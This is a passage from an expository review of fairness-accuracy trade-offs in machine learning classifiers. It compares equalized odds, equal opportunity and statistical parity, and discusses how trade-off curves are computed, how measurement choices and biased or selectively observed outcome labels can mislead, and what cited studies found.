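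Fairness can justify raising both groups' error rates to narrow the gap between them only when the inputs are group-skewed rather than group-balanced, because the trade-off curve then includes a stretch where both rates rise as the gap shrinks. The 90/10 and 70/30 predictor is group-skewed, since even the bank's best decisions give the second group three times the first group's error rate. That bank knew everyone's group, so it could narrow the gap by making worse decisions for the first group alone. A bank that can't use group membership may have to raise both groups' error rates.

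Liang and colleagues then consider a regulator who controls the inputs while someone else, who cares only about accuracy, chooses the algorithm. The regulator can ban an input, make it coarser or add noise to it. If the algorithm may use group membership, banning any other input that matters for decisions is worse than some less drastic restriction, however much weight the regulator gives to fairness. Banning group membership is worse for every such regulator exactly when the remaining inputs are group-balanced. In university admissions, a ban on test scores can therefore make sense only if the university is barred from considering group membership.

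### Limits set by the data and limits set by the model

A classifier that meets equalized odds may be inaccurate because the data contain too little information or because the model uses that information badly. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) separate these causes by estimating the best fairness-accuracy trade-off curve that any classifier could achieve. They call this limit "aleatoric discrimination" because it comes from the data. They call the gap between an actual classifier and the limit "epistemic discrimination", which a better model or fairness method could remove.

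For two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, accuracy and the fairness gaps depend on only four error rates once the base rates and group sizes are known. Wang and colleagues therefore search for the best combination of rates instead of examining every possible classifier. Some combinations may be impossible because the features don't contain enough information. To rule these out, the researchers use a 1950s theorem by the statistician David Blackwell about when one source of information is more useful than another. Their algorithm finds the most accurate combination, checks whether the features could support it, adds a constraint if not, and repeats.

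This check is essential for equalized odds. Stopping after the first round, before any such constraint applied, gave an estimated limit close to 100% accuracy at every permitted gap. A perfect predictor meets equalized odds, so a calculation that doesn't account for how well the features can predict the outcome will always produce a flat curve.

With the check in place, Wang and colleagues compared the limit with five existing fairness methods, including Hardt and colleagues' adjustment. They used the Adult, COMPAS and German Credit data and a US survey of high school students. The best methods came close to the limit, which suggests that the estimate is tight and that new methods would gain little on these datasets. However, they trained the classifiers on each full dataset and drew the test data from the same records. This removed sampling error from the comparison, but a bank deciding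 on new applicants would probably fall further short of the limit.

Hardt and colleagues had already shown why adjusting a good model can work well. Suppose that at every threshold, a bank's scores have true and false positive rates within one percentage point of those of the best possible scores. Then the most accurate classifier the bank can get by adjusting its scores to meet equalized odds is at most 2.8 percentage points less accurate than the best possible classifier that meets it.

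In their second experiment, Wang and colleagues made the data worse for one group. They erased each feature with a probability of 10%, 50% or 70% for women in the Adult data and Black defendants in the COMPAS data, but always 10% for men and white defendants. They filled each blank with the feature's most common value. As more of one group's data disappeared, both the limit and the accuracy of the fairness method they tested fell.

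Erasing data would lower accuracy even without a fairness requirement, so the fall in the limit overstates the additional accuracy lost to equalized odds. But the experiment does show that a limit "set by the data" need not be permanent, because restoring the missing values would raise it. No fairness method could exceed that limit using the incomplete records.

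## What do measured trade-off curves show, and how can they mislead?

The classifiers that Chai and colleagues trained for their 2026 paper lost about as much accuracy under equalized odds as under parity. The paper's plots show almost no loss for equalized odds and a larger one for parity, but the nearly flat line for equalized odds comes from a calculation rather than from those classifiers. Results in other studies vary widely, partly because the studies allow different classifiers and compute the fairness gap differently.

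### Where the flat curve comes from

Chai and colleagues compared men and women in the Adult data, and Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data. They also compared men and women in CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs, where the task was to predict whether a face has the label "attractive".

They trained an ordinary neural network on 80% of each dataset, tested it on the other 20%, and repeated this three times.

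The curves themselves do not come from classifiers trained to be fair. They come from a calculation with four numbers: each group's true positive rate, and each group's true negative rate, which is the share of people with a negative outcome who correctly get a negative prediction. As in Wang and colleagues' method, a computer searches for the most accurate combination of rates at each limit on the gap. The ordinary networks supply two further limits:

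- Overall accuracy can't exceed that of the ordinary network.
- Accuracy within a group can't exceed the best that an ordinary network achieved for that group, whether it trained on everyone or on that group alone.

This calculation produced the almost flat equalized odds curves and the falling parity curves on all three datasets. Chai and colleagues concluded that equalized odds doesn't inherently conflict with accuracy.

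### Why the calculation gives a flat line

The two limits cap how often a classifier is right in each group, but they don't restrict which errors it makes. Suppose the ordinary network is 80% accurate in both groups. The calculation can then set all four rates to 80%, so that the classifier is right about 80% of the positives and 80% of the negatives in each group. Each group's accuracy is still 80%, whatever its base rate, and the equalized odds gap is zero, so the curve is flat at 80%. The curve would also be flat for any other two groups that the network predicts equally accurately.

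A real classifier may not be able to reach those rates. In the earlier example with evenly spread scores, the bank was 71.25% accurate in both groups, so the calculation would put the equalized odds curve at 71.25% throughout. But the most accurate rule that meets equalized odds is 70.7% accurate.

The line can be flat even if one group is easier to predict than the other. Suppose the base rates are 60% and 40%, and the network is 82% accurate in the first group and 78% in the second. A true positive rate of 90% and a true negative rate of 70% in both groups would give those accuracies with no gap in either rate.

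When the groups' accuracies are further apart, the line does fall, but it may not fall far enough. In the previous section, one predictor had true and false positive rates of 90% and 10% in the first group, and 70% and 30% in the second. Equalized odds lowered its accuracy from 80% to 70%. The calculation would lower it only to 75%, because it allows a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 50% in both groups. No adjustment of the bank's predictions can produce those rates in the second group. Wang and colleagues' estimate of the best possible curve had the same weakness until they checked whether the features could support each combination of rates.

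The parity curve is also puzzling. The calculation can meet parity by making the errors wrong refusals in the group with the higher base rate and wrong approvals in the other. If the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference in base rates, these errors are enough to close the gap, and the parity curve should be flat as well.

On the Adult data, the ordinary network misclassified 14.8% of people. About two thirds of the people are men, so the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 22 percentage points, however the errors are divided. The base rates differ by only about 20 points in the copies of the data described earlier, so the limits stated in the paper imply a flat parity line for Adult, yet the published line falls. Perhaps the code includes a limit that the paper doesn't mention. Until that is clear, the contrast between the two published curves is weak evidence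 of a difference between the criteria.

Chai and colleagues criticize earlier frontiers because some trained classifiers did better than these supposed limits. Their own frontier avoids this problem, but that doesn't show it is the true limit, because any frontier set high enough would avoid it too.

### What the trained networks lost

Chai and colleagues also trained networks to be fair. They retrained only the last layer of each ordinary network, adding a separate constant for each group, which works much like a group-specific threshold. The table compares the retrained networks with the ordinary ones. In the table, the equalized odds gap is the sum of the two rate differences, not the larger one.

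| Data | Ordinary accuracy | Equalized odds gap, before and after | Accuracy lost | Parity gap, before and after | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 65.6% | 38.9, 1.0 points | 1.7 points | 22.9, 1.3 points | 1.3 points |
| Adult | 85.2% | 20.7, 3.1 points | 1.7 points | 17.7, 3.0 points | 1.5 points |
| CelebA | 82.7% | 26.4, 3.0 points | 1.1 points | 18.6, 2.9 points | 1.5 points |

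Equalized odds lowered accuracy more than parity did on two datasets and less on the third. None of these differences means much, because each accuracy had a reported uncertainty of 0.3 to 1.2 points. Another table in the paper lists the COMPAS network's accuracy as 64.7% at the same equalized odds gap, which would reduce its accuracy loss from 1.7 points to 0.9.

The losses may be similar partly because closing one gap also narrowed the other. In a further test on Adult, a single network had a parity gap of 4.4 points and an equalized odds gap of 3.5 points, with 83.4% accuracy.

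A fourth dataset, on drug use, had three possible outcomes instead of two. On this dataset, parity lowered accuracy by 4.2 points and equalized odds lowered it by 1.9. But the dataset has only 1,885 people, so the test set had fewer than 400.

Chai and colleagues also estimated how much accuracy their method would lose if it met equalized odds exactly. They assumed that the network's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in every group and for both outcomes. The estimated loss was 1.3 points on COMPAS, 2.9 on CelebA and 4.4 on Adult. They interpret the distance from the flat line as a shortcoming of the method, but given how the line was calculated, part of that distance is probably a loss that no method could avoid.

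### An early measurement with credit scores

Ten years earlier, Hardt and colleagues had found a substantial loss from equalized odds. They used 301,536 credit scores from 2003 and compared Asian, Black, Hispanic and white borrowers. A person counted as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months.

Their hypothetical lender breaks even on borrowers with an 82% chance of not defaulting, so a bad loan loses about 4.6 times as much as a good loan earns. With no fairness requirement, the lender chooses the most profitable threshold for each group. The table shows how much of that maximum profit the lender keeps under other rules.

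| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | 69.8% |

Parity cost the lender the most, but equalized odds still cost a fifth of the profit, nearly three times as much as equal opportunity. The scores predicted default more accurately for white borrowers than for the other groups, and under equalized odds the lender couldn't use that extra accuracy.

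These figures are shares of profit at a gap of zero, so they can't be plotted on an accuracy curve. They also depend on the definition of default. At the usual cutoff for the best loan rates, about 18% of people defaulted on some account, but only about 2% would default on a particular new loan. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader definition because it shows the difference between equalized odds and equal opportunity more clearly. The study therefore shows how the criteria can differ, but its figures don't estimate what a lender today would lose.

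### Curves that start from a perfect predictor

*FACT* (Kim, Chen and Talwalkar, 2020) introduced the kind of calculation that Chai and colleagues later revised. The calculation starts with a table that counts the right and wrong approvals and refusals in each group. It then searches for the version of that table that best balances accuracy and fairness.

One version of the curve allows every table that matches the number of positive and negative outcomes in each group. This includes the perfect predictor's table, so equalized odds can never require a loss of accuracy. Kim and colleagues recognize that 100% accuracy is unrealistic and suggest reading the curve relative to the best possible classifier, whose error rate on the Adult data they put at about 12%. But even where the curve shows no loss, the best possible classifier may lose accuracy under equalized odds because, unlike a perfect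 predictor, it has errors to equalize.

Their other version starts with a trained classifier and allows only the tables that random changes to its decisions could produce. This is more realistic, but it can underestimate what a bank that has the classifier's scores could achieve. Chai and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition on the ROC curves, a bank that can also move its thresholds always has a more accurate option with the same equalized odds gap.

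*Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti, 2024) estimates two curves for each problem by training neural networks with different weights on fairness. The "label-space" curve is for an oracle that knows each person's outcome and group. The "data-space" curve is for a classifier that has to predict the outcome from the available features.

In two of the tests, the networks predicted whether a face in CelebA had high cheekbones and whether people in US census data had a job. For both equal opportunity and equalized odds, the label-space curve, which assumes the outcomes are known, was almost flat at 100% accuracy. The data-space curve, which requires predicting the outcomes from the data, fell from about 80% accuracy when the fairness requirement was loose to about 60% when it was strict.

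Dehdashtian and colleagues' data-space curves show that equal opportunity and equalized odds do force the classifiers people can build to give up some accuracy. They still conclude that these criteria are more practical than parity because they don't require that sacrifice, which is true only of their oracle.

The size of the drop is uncertain because the researchers estimated the curves without setting aside any data for testing, and they warn that their method may not find the best classifier. In a third test, on predicting sex from photographs of people of seven racial groups, they found no trade-off. The data-space classifier for equalized odds was 97.9% accurate with a gap of 1.1 points. A perfect predictor would have had a parity gap of only 3.1 points, because the share of men and women was similar in every group.

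They also tested existing image models. Among more than 900 supervised models, the more accurate ones tended to have smaller equalized odds gaps. But among about 100 models that classify images by matching them to text descriptions, the more accurate ones had larger gaps on the photographs from the third test.

### Comparing methods fairly

A fairness method can look good because it started from a good classifier. Suppose one team starts with an 80% accurate classifier and reaches the required gap between groups at 79% accuracy, while another starts at 85% and reaches it at 82%. The second team ends with the more accurate classifier, even though it lost more accuracy. A weak starting classifier can also make the accuracy lost to fairness look small, since less accurate classifiers often have less accuracy to lose.

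The comparison can also fail if the methods are not equally strict. Researchers usually apply Hardt and colleagues' adjustment until the equalized odds gap is zero, but many newer methods leave a small gap and so lose less accuracy.

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, corrected for both problems. They trained about 11,000 models on six datasets, including five prediction tasks from US census surveys with between 0.6 and 2.3 million people each. For each of the main census tasks, they trained 1,000 models of 20 types, some with fairness methods and some without, and compared four racial groups. They then did the following:

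1. For every model, they chose the group thresholds that gave the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. They call this step "unprocessing" because it removes the effect of any fairness requirement on the thresholds.
2. They selected the model that was most accurate after this step.
3. They adjusted that one model's thresholds to meet each permitted equalized odds gap, using lotteries where necessary.
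4. They compared the resulting curve with all 1,000 original models on new data.

In every case, the single adjusted model was at least as good as all the others at every gap, within the margin of error. The best curve therefore depended on the quality of the scores, and the more complicated fairness methods did not improve on group thresholds.

In three of the five census tasks, the selected model came from a fairness method, apparently because training with that method had also produced better scores. Extra computing may be part of the reason, as one fairness method took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model.

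Cruz and Hardt tested only equalized odds and only tabular data, so their result may not hold for parity or for images. Still, their result suggests caution about small advantages over threshold adjustment. In Chai and colleagues' experiments, retraining the last layer was 0.3 to 1.3 points more accurate than an existing threshold-adjustment method, but the reported uncertainty was about as large, and the two methods reached different fairness gaps.

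Cruz and Hardt also rejected the COMPAS data, which appear in many of the published curves, citing earlier research that found biased measurements in them and features that reveal the outcome. They rejected German Credit too, because it has only 1,000 people, dates from 1973 to 1975 and doesn't let researchers determine each person's sex accurately.

### Estimating the best possible curve from probabilities

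The November 2026 paper by Sharma and colleagues avoids both the impossible error rates and the dependence on a particular training method. Its analysis needs only each person's group and probability of a positive outcome.

The method uses one part of the data to estimate the group shares and thresholds, and the other part to estimate the error and the gap. It then varies the unfairness penalty λ to trace the curve. Because it always measures the error of an actual threshold rule, it can't combine rates that no rule could produce.

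Sharma and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of data:

- Artificial data with 100 features, for which they could calculate the true probabilities.
- CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs that about 50 people each labelled. The share of people who chose a label served as its probability. One way of sorting the pictures, such as animals or objects, served as the outcome and another as the group.
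- The Adult data, with probabilities from a logistic regression.

Sharma and colleagues compared their estimates with four other methods, averaging over five runs. Their curve had a lower error than the classifiers from three of those methods and varied the least between runs. The fourth method, which estimates a limit for parity instead of training a classifier, usually gave an even lower error. They say this method solves a substitute problem and that its limit may be impossible to reach. Several of the other methods stayed well short of the best possible accuracy even with no fairness requirement, so their distance from the limit was not all due to fairness.

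The accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the probabilities. Overconfident probabilities make the task look easier than it is, so the curve is too optimistic. A simple model that misses useful patterns can make the curve too pessimistic, and a better model could then beat the estimated limit. This matters for the Adult data, where the true probabilities are unknown.

The paper covers parity and equal opportunity but not equalized odds, so its results can't establish how flat the equalized odds curve should be. Wang and colleagues' method from the previous section is more relevant to that question.

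### The same gap on different scales

Researchers combine the two differences in equalized odds in different ways. For the bank in the first section, the true positive rates differed by 10 points and the false positive rates by 20. Cruz and Hardt would report the larger difference (20 points), Chai and colleagues the sum (30 points), and Dehdashtian and colleagues the average (15 points). Kim and colleagues multiply each difference by the two groups' shares of the population with that outcome, square the results and add them.

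| Formula | The bank's equalized odds gap |
|---|---|
| Larger difference | 0.20 |
| Sum of the differences | 0.30 |
| Average difference | 0.15 |
| Sum of weighted squares | 0.000125 |

The first three are easy to confuse because they have the same order of magnitude. A limit of 0.10 on the sum allows differences of 5 points in each rate, while the same limit on the average allows 10 points in each. A change of formula alone can therefore make a curve look steeper or flatter near zero.

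The fourth formula also changes which errors matter. On the Adult data, women with high incomes are a small share of the population, so differences in true positive rates get very little weight. With the group sizes and base rates from Zhao and Gordon's copy of the data, a 100-point difference in true positive rates would add only 0.00006 to the gap, while a 10-point difference in false positive rates would add 0.00018.

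Kim and colleagues write that accuracy on these data begins to fall only when the gap is below 0.01. If the plotted gap follows their formula, 0.01 corresponds to a difference of about 74 percentage points in false positive rates when true positive rates are equal, not the one point a reader might assume.

Plotting parity and equalized odds curves on the same axes raises a similar problem, because the same horizontal position doesn't mean that the two requirements are equally strict. In Chai and colleagues' plots, a limit of 10 points allows a 10-point difference in selection rates under parity, but under equalized odds the differences in two rates can total no more than 10 points.

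The number of groups also affects the reported gap, which is usually the largest difference between any two groups. On Cruz and Hardt's income data, the most accurate model had an equalized odds gap of 0.38 with four racial groups. When they repeated the experiment with only the two largest groups, the gap was 0.16.

### Smaller gaps from fewer approvals

A bank can also narrow its parity gap by approving fewer people, as Žliobaitė warned in a 2015 paper. Both accuracy and the possible size of the gap depend on how many people a classifier accepts, so comparing classifiers with different acceptance rates can be misleading.

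In the example with evenly spread scores, a common threshold of 0.5 gave a parity gap of 25 points. If the bank raises the threshold to 0.95 for everyone, it approves 6.25% of the first group and nobody in the second. The gap falls to 6.25 points, even though the first group now gets every loan.

Žliobaitė proposes dividing the gap by the largest gap possible at the same overall acceptance rate. At the original threshold, the bank approves half of all applicants, so the gap could be as large as 100 points and the adjusted gap is 25%. At the threshold of 0.95, the gap is the largest possible, so the adjusted gap is 100%.

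Accuracy needs a similar correction. In Žliobaitė's sample of the Adult data, 24.7% of people have high incomes. A classifier that predicts a low income for everyone is 75.3% accurate, while a lottery that predicts a high income for a random 24.7% of people is 62.8% accurate. Neither uses any information about individuals, yet their accuracies differ by 12.5 percentage points. Žliobaitė therefore compares each classifier's accuracy with that of a lottery that predicts a high income for the same share of people.

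The acceptance rate can also be a result worth reporting. In Hardt and colleagues' credit study, equalized odds made the lender more cautious, so people in every group who would not default found it slightly harder to get a loan. In their study of pretrial detention, Corbett-Davies and colleagues set every rule to detain 30% of defendants, which avoided this effect.

### How much of a gap is chance?

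Suppose a bank tests a classifier on 100 people from each of two groups, and 30 people in each group have a positive outcome. The classifier's underlying selection rate is 40% and its true positive rate is 80% in both groups, so any measured difference between the groups is due to chance. Each group's selection rate is measured on all 100 people, so its standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. The true positive rate is measured only on the 30 people with a positive outcome, so its standard error is larger, at √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30), or 7.3 points.

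A gap compares two such rates, and chance errors in both can push them apart. Because a gap is never negative, these errors don't average out to zero. The table shows the gap the bank should expect to measure even if its classifier treats the groups identically. (The false positive rate is about 23%, which follows from the other figures.)

| Gap | Average measured gap when the true gap is zero |
|---|---|
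| Parity | 5.5 points |
| Equal opportunity | 8.2 points |
| Equalized odds, larger difference | 10.0 points |
| Equalized odds, sum of differences | 13.9 points |

With samples this small, a curve can't show whether a classifier's equalized odds gap is zero or 5 points. To reduce the standard error of the true positive rate to one point, the bank would need about 5,300 people from each group. It would need only 2,400 for the selection rate, because everyone in the group counts toward it, so parity is easier to measure as well as quicker to check.

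Hardt and colleagues set sampling error aside in their theory, arguing that a few rates can be estimated very precisely when the groups and outcomes are reasonably balanced. That assumption was fair for their 301,536 credit scores, but many employers and hospitals have far fewer records, especially for minorities.

A curve can also be too optimistic when researchers choose classifiers and measure them on the same data. Chai and colleagues found that Hardt and colleagues' adjustment, which is meant to close the equalized odds gap completely, left a gap of 9.9 to 11.8 points on the test data, measured as a sum of differences. Chance in the test data can't explain the gap for CelebA, where the test set had about 40,000 photographs. More likely, the networks' error rates on their training data differed from those on new photographs, so adjustments that worked on the training data didn't work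 on the new photographs. Cruz and Hardt reduced this problem by setting aside one fifth of the data for choosing models and thresholds and another fifth for the final test.

Even the best thresholds have to be estimated, because under parity each one depends on the group's share of the population. Sharma and colleagues proved how many people are enough to estimate a threshold. Suppose the correct threshold is 0.1 away from 0.5 and the bank wants to be 95% sure of estimating it to within 0.01. By their formula, about 3,500 people are enough if the group is half the population, and about 88,000 are enough if it is a tenth. Smaller samples would often be enough, but these numbers show why the curve is harder to estimate when one group is small.

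Fallah and colleagues study who bears the resulting errors. They consider a lender that must use one linear model for two groups and wants a particular balance between the groups' errors. They measure unfairness as the difference between the groups' average squared errors, so the results don't apply directly to equalized odds. With limited data, the lender can't find the ideal model. The estimated model is worse overall by the lender's own standard, but it can be better than the ideal model for one group and much worse for the other. The lender may therefore unintentionally favour one group.

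The remedy depends on what the lender already knows. If it knows the characteristics of all its applicants and lacks only repayment records, it should collect more records from the group that matters more to its chosen balance, has less predictable outcomes or has more varied characteristics. If it also has to learn the applicants' characteristics from the sample, and repayment depends on them very differently in the two groups, it should collect similar numbers of records from both.

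Fallah and colleagues also give a limit on the error along the entire curve at once. This limit shrinks with the square root of the number of people sampled from each group, so halving it takes about four times as much data. But more data of the same kind won't correct errors in the recorded outcomes.

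## When is a criterion that ignores the outcome the better choice?

Researchers calculate accuracy and equalized odds by comparing predictions with recorded outcomes, so errors in the records affect both. Statistical parity doesn't use outcomes, so an employer can still measure it when its outcome records are wrong or missing. For the same reason, an employer can meet parity even if it selects unqualified people.

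### When the records miss qualified people

Suppose an employer has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and half of each group is truly qualified. The records are right about the first group but miss 40% of the qualified people in the second, perhaps because past managers underrated them. The records therefore list 50 qualified people in the first group and 30 in the second.

A predictor that copies the records selects exactly those people. Measured against the records, it is 100% accurate and has no equalized odds gap. In truth, it selects only 60% of the second group's qualified people and is 80% accurate in that group. The 20-point parity gap is the only problem an auditor with only the records would see.

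To meet parity, the employer selects 20 more people from the second group. The records list all 20 as unqualified, so recorded accuracy in that group falls to 80% whoever they are. True accuracy depends on which people the employer adds:

| People selected in the second group | Recorded accuracy in that group | True accuracy in that group | True equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 30 in the records | 100% | 80% | 40 points |
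| Those 30 and the 20 the records missed | 80% | 100% | 0 |
| Those 30 and 20 others at random | 80% | 71% | 29 points |

The additions raise true accuracy only if more than half of them are qualified, so the employer needs features that help identify the people the records missed. If the employer chooses them at random, only about 6 of the 20 are qualified, but the true equalized odds gap still narrows because some of the missed people now get a job.

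Now suppose that the records are right and only 30% of the second group is qualified. The data are the same, but the predictor that copies them is perfect, and requiring parity lowers its true accuracy in the second group to 80%. The employer cannot determine from these records which situation it is in.

### Measuring accuracy against the true outcomes

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, studied this problem with simulated errors, since real datasets rarely include unbiased outcomes. They generated all the data for some experiments and used the COMPAS data for others, where they treated the recorded reoffending as true and removed people until both groups had the same base rate. They then corrupted the outcomes in a way that depended on group membership, trained classifiers on the corrupted outcomes, and tested them against both the corrupted and the original ones. They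 mainly measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases the classifier finds.

Classifiers that came closer to parity sometimes scored lower when tested against the corrupted outcomes, as in most published curves. But they scored higher than the ordinary classifier when tested against the true outcomes, and their advantage grew as the researchers added more errors.

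Part of this result follows from the setup, because the researchers had made the groups equal. They acknowledge that the argument can appear to "beg the question", but reply that a random classifier also meets parity, so better accuracy was possible but not guaranteed. According to NeurIPS's page on *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), reviewers accepted the paper for its ideas but found its experiments weak.

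A more demanding test kept the groups' different base rates in the COMPAS data. Parity lowered true performance when the outcomes contained few errors, but raised it when they contained many. Parity can therefore help even if the groups differ somewhat. Suppose that 40% of the second group in the earlier example is qualified, but the records list only 20%. To match the first group's selection rate of 50%, the employer adds 30 people. If it can identify the 20 qualified people the records missed, it adds them and 10 unqualified people, and true accuracy in that group rises from 80% to 90%.

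### Which criteria lead back to the best classifier?

In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) ask when a fairness criterion leads to the truly most accurate classifier despite biased training data. They assume that this classifier selects the same share of each group and makes equally many errors in both, which means the true base rates are equal. In one of their models, a random subset of the disadvantaged group's qualified people is recorded as unqualified.

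Suppose that half of each group is qualified, that the features show exactly who is, and that the records miss a random 70% of the qualified people in the second group. Among people in that group who look qualified, only 30% have a positive record. A classifier that maximizes recorded accuracy therefore refuses the whole group. The table shows what happens if the employer instead maximizes recorded accuracy subject to a fairness criterion, also measured on the records:

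| Requirement | Recorded accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 75% |
| Equal opportunity | 82.5% | 100% |
| Parity | 82.5% | 100% |
| Equalized odds | 72.2% | 89.7% |

A trade-off curve drawn from the records would show equal opportunity lowering accuracy by 10 points, when in fact it raises accuracy by 25.

Equal opportunity works here because the people with positive records are a random sample of the group's qualified people. A classifier that selects every qualified person also selects everyone with a positive record, so its recorded true positive rate is 100% in both groups. If the employer refused the whole second group, it would also have to refuse everyone with a positive record in the first group, and its recorded accuracy would be much lower.

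Equalized odds works less well because the 35 people the records missed count as false positives, so the best classifier has a recorded false positive rate of 41% in the second group and zero in the first. To equalize these rates, the employer selects 41% of the first group's unqualified people.

Blum and Stangl also proved how bad the data can be before equal opportunity stops working. Let r be the disadvantaged group's share of the population, η (eta) the best classifier's true error rate, and ν (nu) the share of that group's qualified people whom the records miss. Equal opportunity recovers the best classifier if

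(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

The expression compares the recorded accuracy of the best classifier with that of refusing everyone. In the example, it equals 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If the disadvantaged group is at most a third of the population and the best classifier is wrong less than a quarter of the time, the condition holds however many qualified people the records miss, short of all of them.

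Parity appears to work in this model, contrary to what Blum and Stangl write. Errors in the records don't change anyone's features, so the best classifier still selects half of each group and meets parity. The condition that makes equal opportunity work is therefore enough for parity too.

Parity does fail in the other main model, in which some of the disadvantaged group's qualified people are missing from the data. If half of them are missing, 75 people remain in that group and the best classifier selects 25, or a third, compared with half of the first group. Removing qualified people at random doesn't change either error rate, so the best classifier still meets equalized odds.

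| Does the truly best classifier meet the criterion on the biased data? | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records list qualified people as unqualified | Yes | No | Yes |
| Qualified people are missing from the data | Yes | Yes | No |

Parity doesn't require outcomes, so an employer with a list of all applicants can enforce it on the full list and avoid the problem of missing people. Wick and colleagues tested this by removing some of one group's positive cases from the training data. Methods that enforced parity on the remaining data overcorrected and became unfair to the other group. A method that enforced parity on a representative set of people without recorded outcomes stayed close to exact parity and outperformed the ordinary classifier.

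Another remedy is to give the disadvantaged group's recorded positives more weight in training. Blum and Stangl proved that this can correct either kind of error alone but may fail when both occur. *How to be fair?* (2024), which re-examines Wick and colleagues' results, found that one such method corrected for people missing from the data but not for wrong records.

*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extended Blum and Stangl's theorem to other kinds of data. The truly best classifier still has to meet equal opportunity and must also satisfy a robustness condition.

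These results depend heavily on which qualified people the records miss. In this section's first example, the predictor could distinguish people with positive records from the rest, so the errors in the records weren't random. It met equal opportunity on the records while rejecting 40% of the second group's qualified people. This could happen, for example, if past managers had underrated applicants from certain schools and the data included each applicant's school. Checking equal opportunity on the records would not reveal the problem in that case, but checking parity would.

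### Tests with two sets of outcomes

A few datasets include both a biased outcome and a better one. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used one that contains the actual school results of 856 students and other people's guesses of those results. They trained classifiers on the guesses, using several fairness methods at different strengths, and tested them against both the guesses and the actual results.

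Fairer classifiers were less accurate when measured against the guesses but more accurate when measured against the actual results. The methods with the best trade-offs on the guesses did worse on the actual results. One likely reason is that a classifier that loses little accuracy on the guesses stays close to them and so keeps their biases.

This is stronger evidence than a simulation because the researchers didn't choose the errors. But it comes from one small dataset, and the actual results may also reflect bias, as Defrance and colleagues note. On much larger census datasets with only one set of outcomes, they found that performance fell as the fairness limit tightened, which is the usual pattern.

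Other recent studies have added errors to the outcomes on purpose. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) compared relabelling some of a disadvantaged group's positive cases as negative with reducing the group's share of the data. Relabelling harmed fairness much more, mainly by lowering the group's true positive rate.

Errors in the recorded outcomes can also make a growing gap between groups appear to shrink. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), a study of models that trace the outlines of objects in images, calls this the "biased ruler effect". The researchers corrupted the outlines for CelebA photographs and measured how well the models' outlines overlapped with both the corrupted and the correct ones. When they raised the level of corruption from 50% to 75%, the gap fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points against the corrupted outlines, but rose from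 5.5 to 17.0 points against the correct ones. Corruption that enlarged the outlines made the gap look larger than it was, with a measured gap of 8.3 points and a true gap of 1.7.

The labels in CelebA, a dataset used for several of the measured trade-off curves, also contain errors. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) reports that people often disagree about them. For one facial feature, training on corrected labels improved the F1 score by about 10%. The label "attractive", which Chai and colleagues' networks predicted, is even more subjective.

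Calibration, like accuracy, can be misleading when it is measured against biased outcomes. In simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a predictor stayed calibrated against the biased outcomes of one group while becoming less and less calibrated against the true ones. In the same simulations, parity lowered accuracy only slightly when past discrimination had affected one feature, but considerably when it had affected another.

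### When outcomes are known only for people who were accepted

A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, so its records may be accurate but don't show whether the people it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

A bank can't measure its true positive rate from approved applicants alone. Everyone in that sample got a loan, so the measured rate is 100% in every group. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, point out that an equal opportunity gap calculated this way is always zero.

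The bank could instead predict whether the refused applicants would have repaid. The bank in the first section approved 64 of the 80 repayers in Group 1 (80%) and 35 of the 50 in Group 2 (70%). Suppose its predictions are right on average for the refused applicants in Group 1, but in Group 2 it estimates that only 5 of those it refused would have repaid, when 15 would have. It then calculates the approval rate for Group 2's repayers as 35 out of 40, or 87.5%, so a 10-point gap in favour of Group 1 looks like a 7.5-point gap in favour of Group 2.

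Valdrighi and colleagues derive how much this kind of error distorts the measured gap. The distortion depends on each group's refusal rate and on how wrong the predictions are for refused applicants. The bank can't observe how wrong those predictions are, so the researchers estimate it from similar people accepted under earlier policies. In partly simulated tests, their training method came close to the fairness and performance of a system that had access to every outcome.

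Another solution is to approve some applicants by lottery. If the bank approves a random tenth of those it would otherwise refuse, it can count each of them ten times in its estimates. In Group 2, it would approve 6 of the 60, and on average 1.5 of those 6 would repay. Its estimate of the number of repayers among the 60 would therefore average 15, which is correct. But a sample of 6 might include no repayers or three, so the estimate would vary widely, and most of the extra loans would end in default.

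In *Don't Throw It Away!*, Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) try to reduce this variation by also learning from the features of refused applicants. Their method still uses lotteries, but in their tests it produced steadier policies than an earlier method that ignored those applicants.

### The arguments for and against parity

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues raised several objections to parity in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), and Hardt and colleagues repeated the main one in 2016. As the first section showed, an employer can meet parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in another, perhaps because it has little data about the second group. Dwork and colleagues also imagined an employer doing this deliberately, so that the new employees' failures would seem to justify excluding their group in future. If the outcomes are reliable, equal opportunity prevents this, because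 rejecting qualified people in the second group would lower that group's true positive rate.

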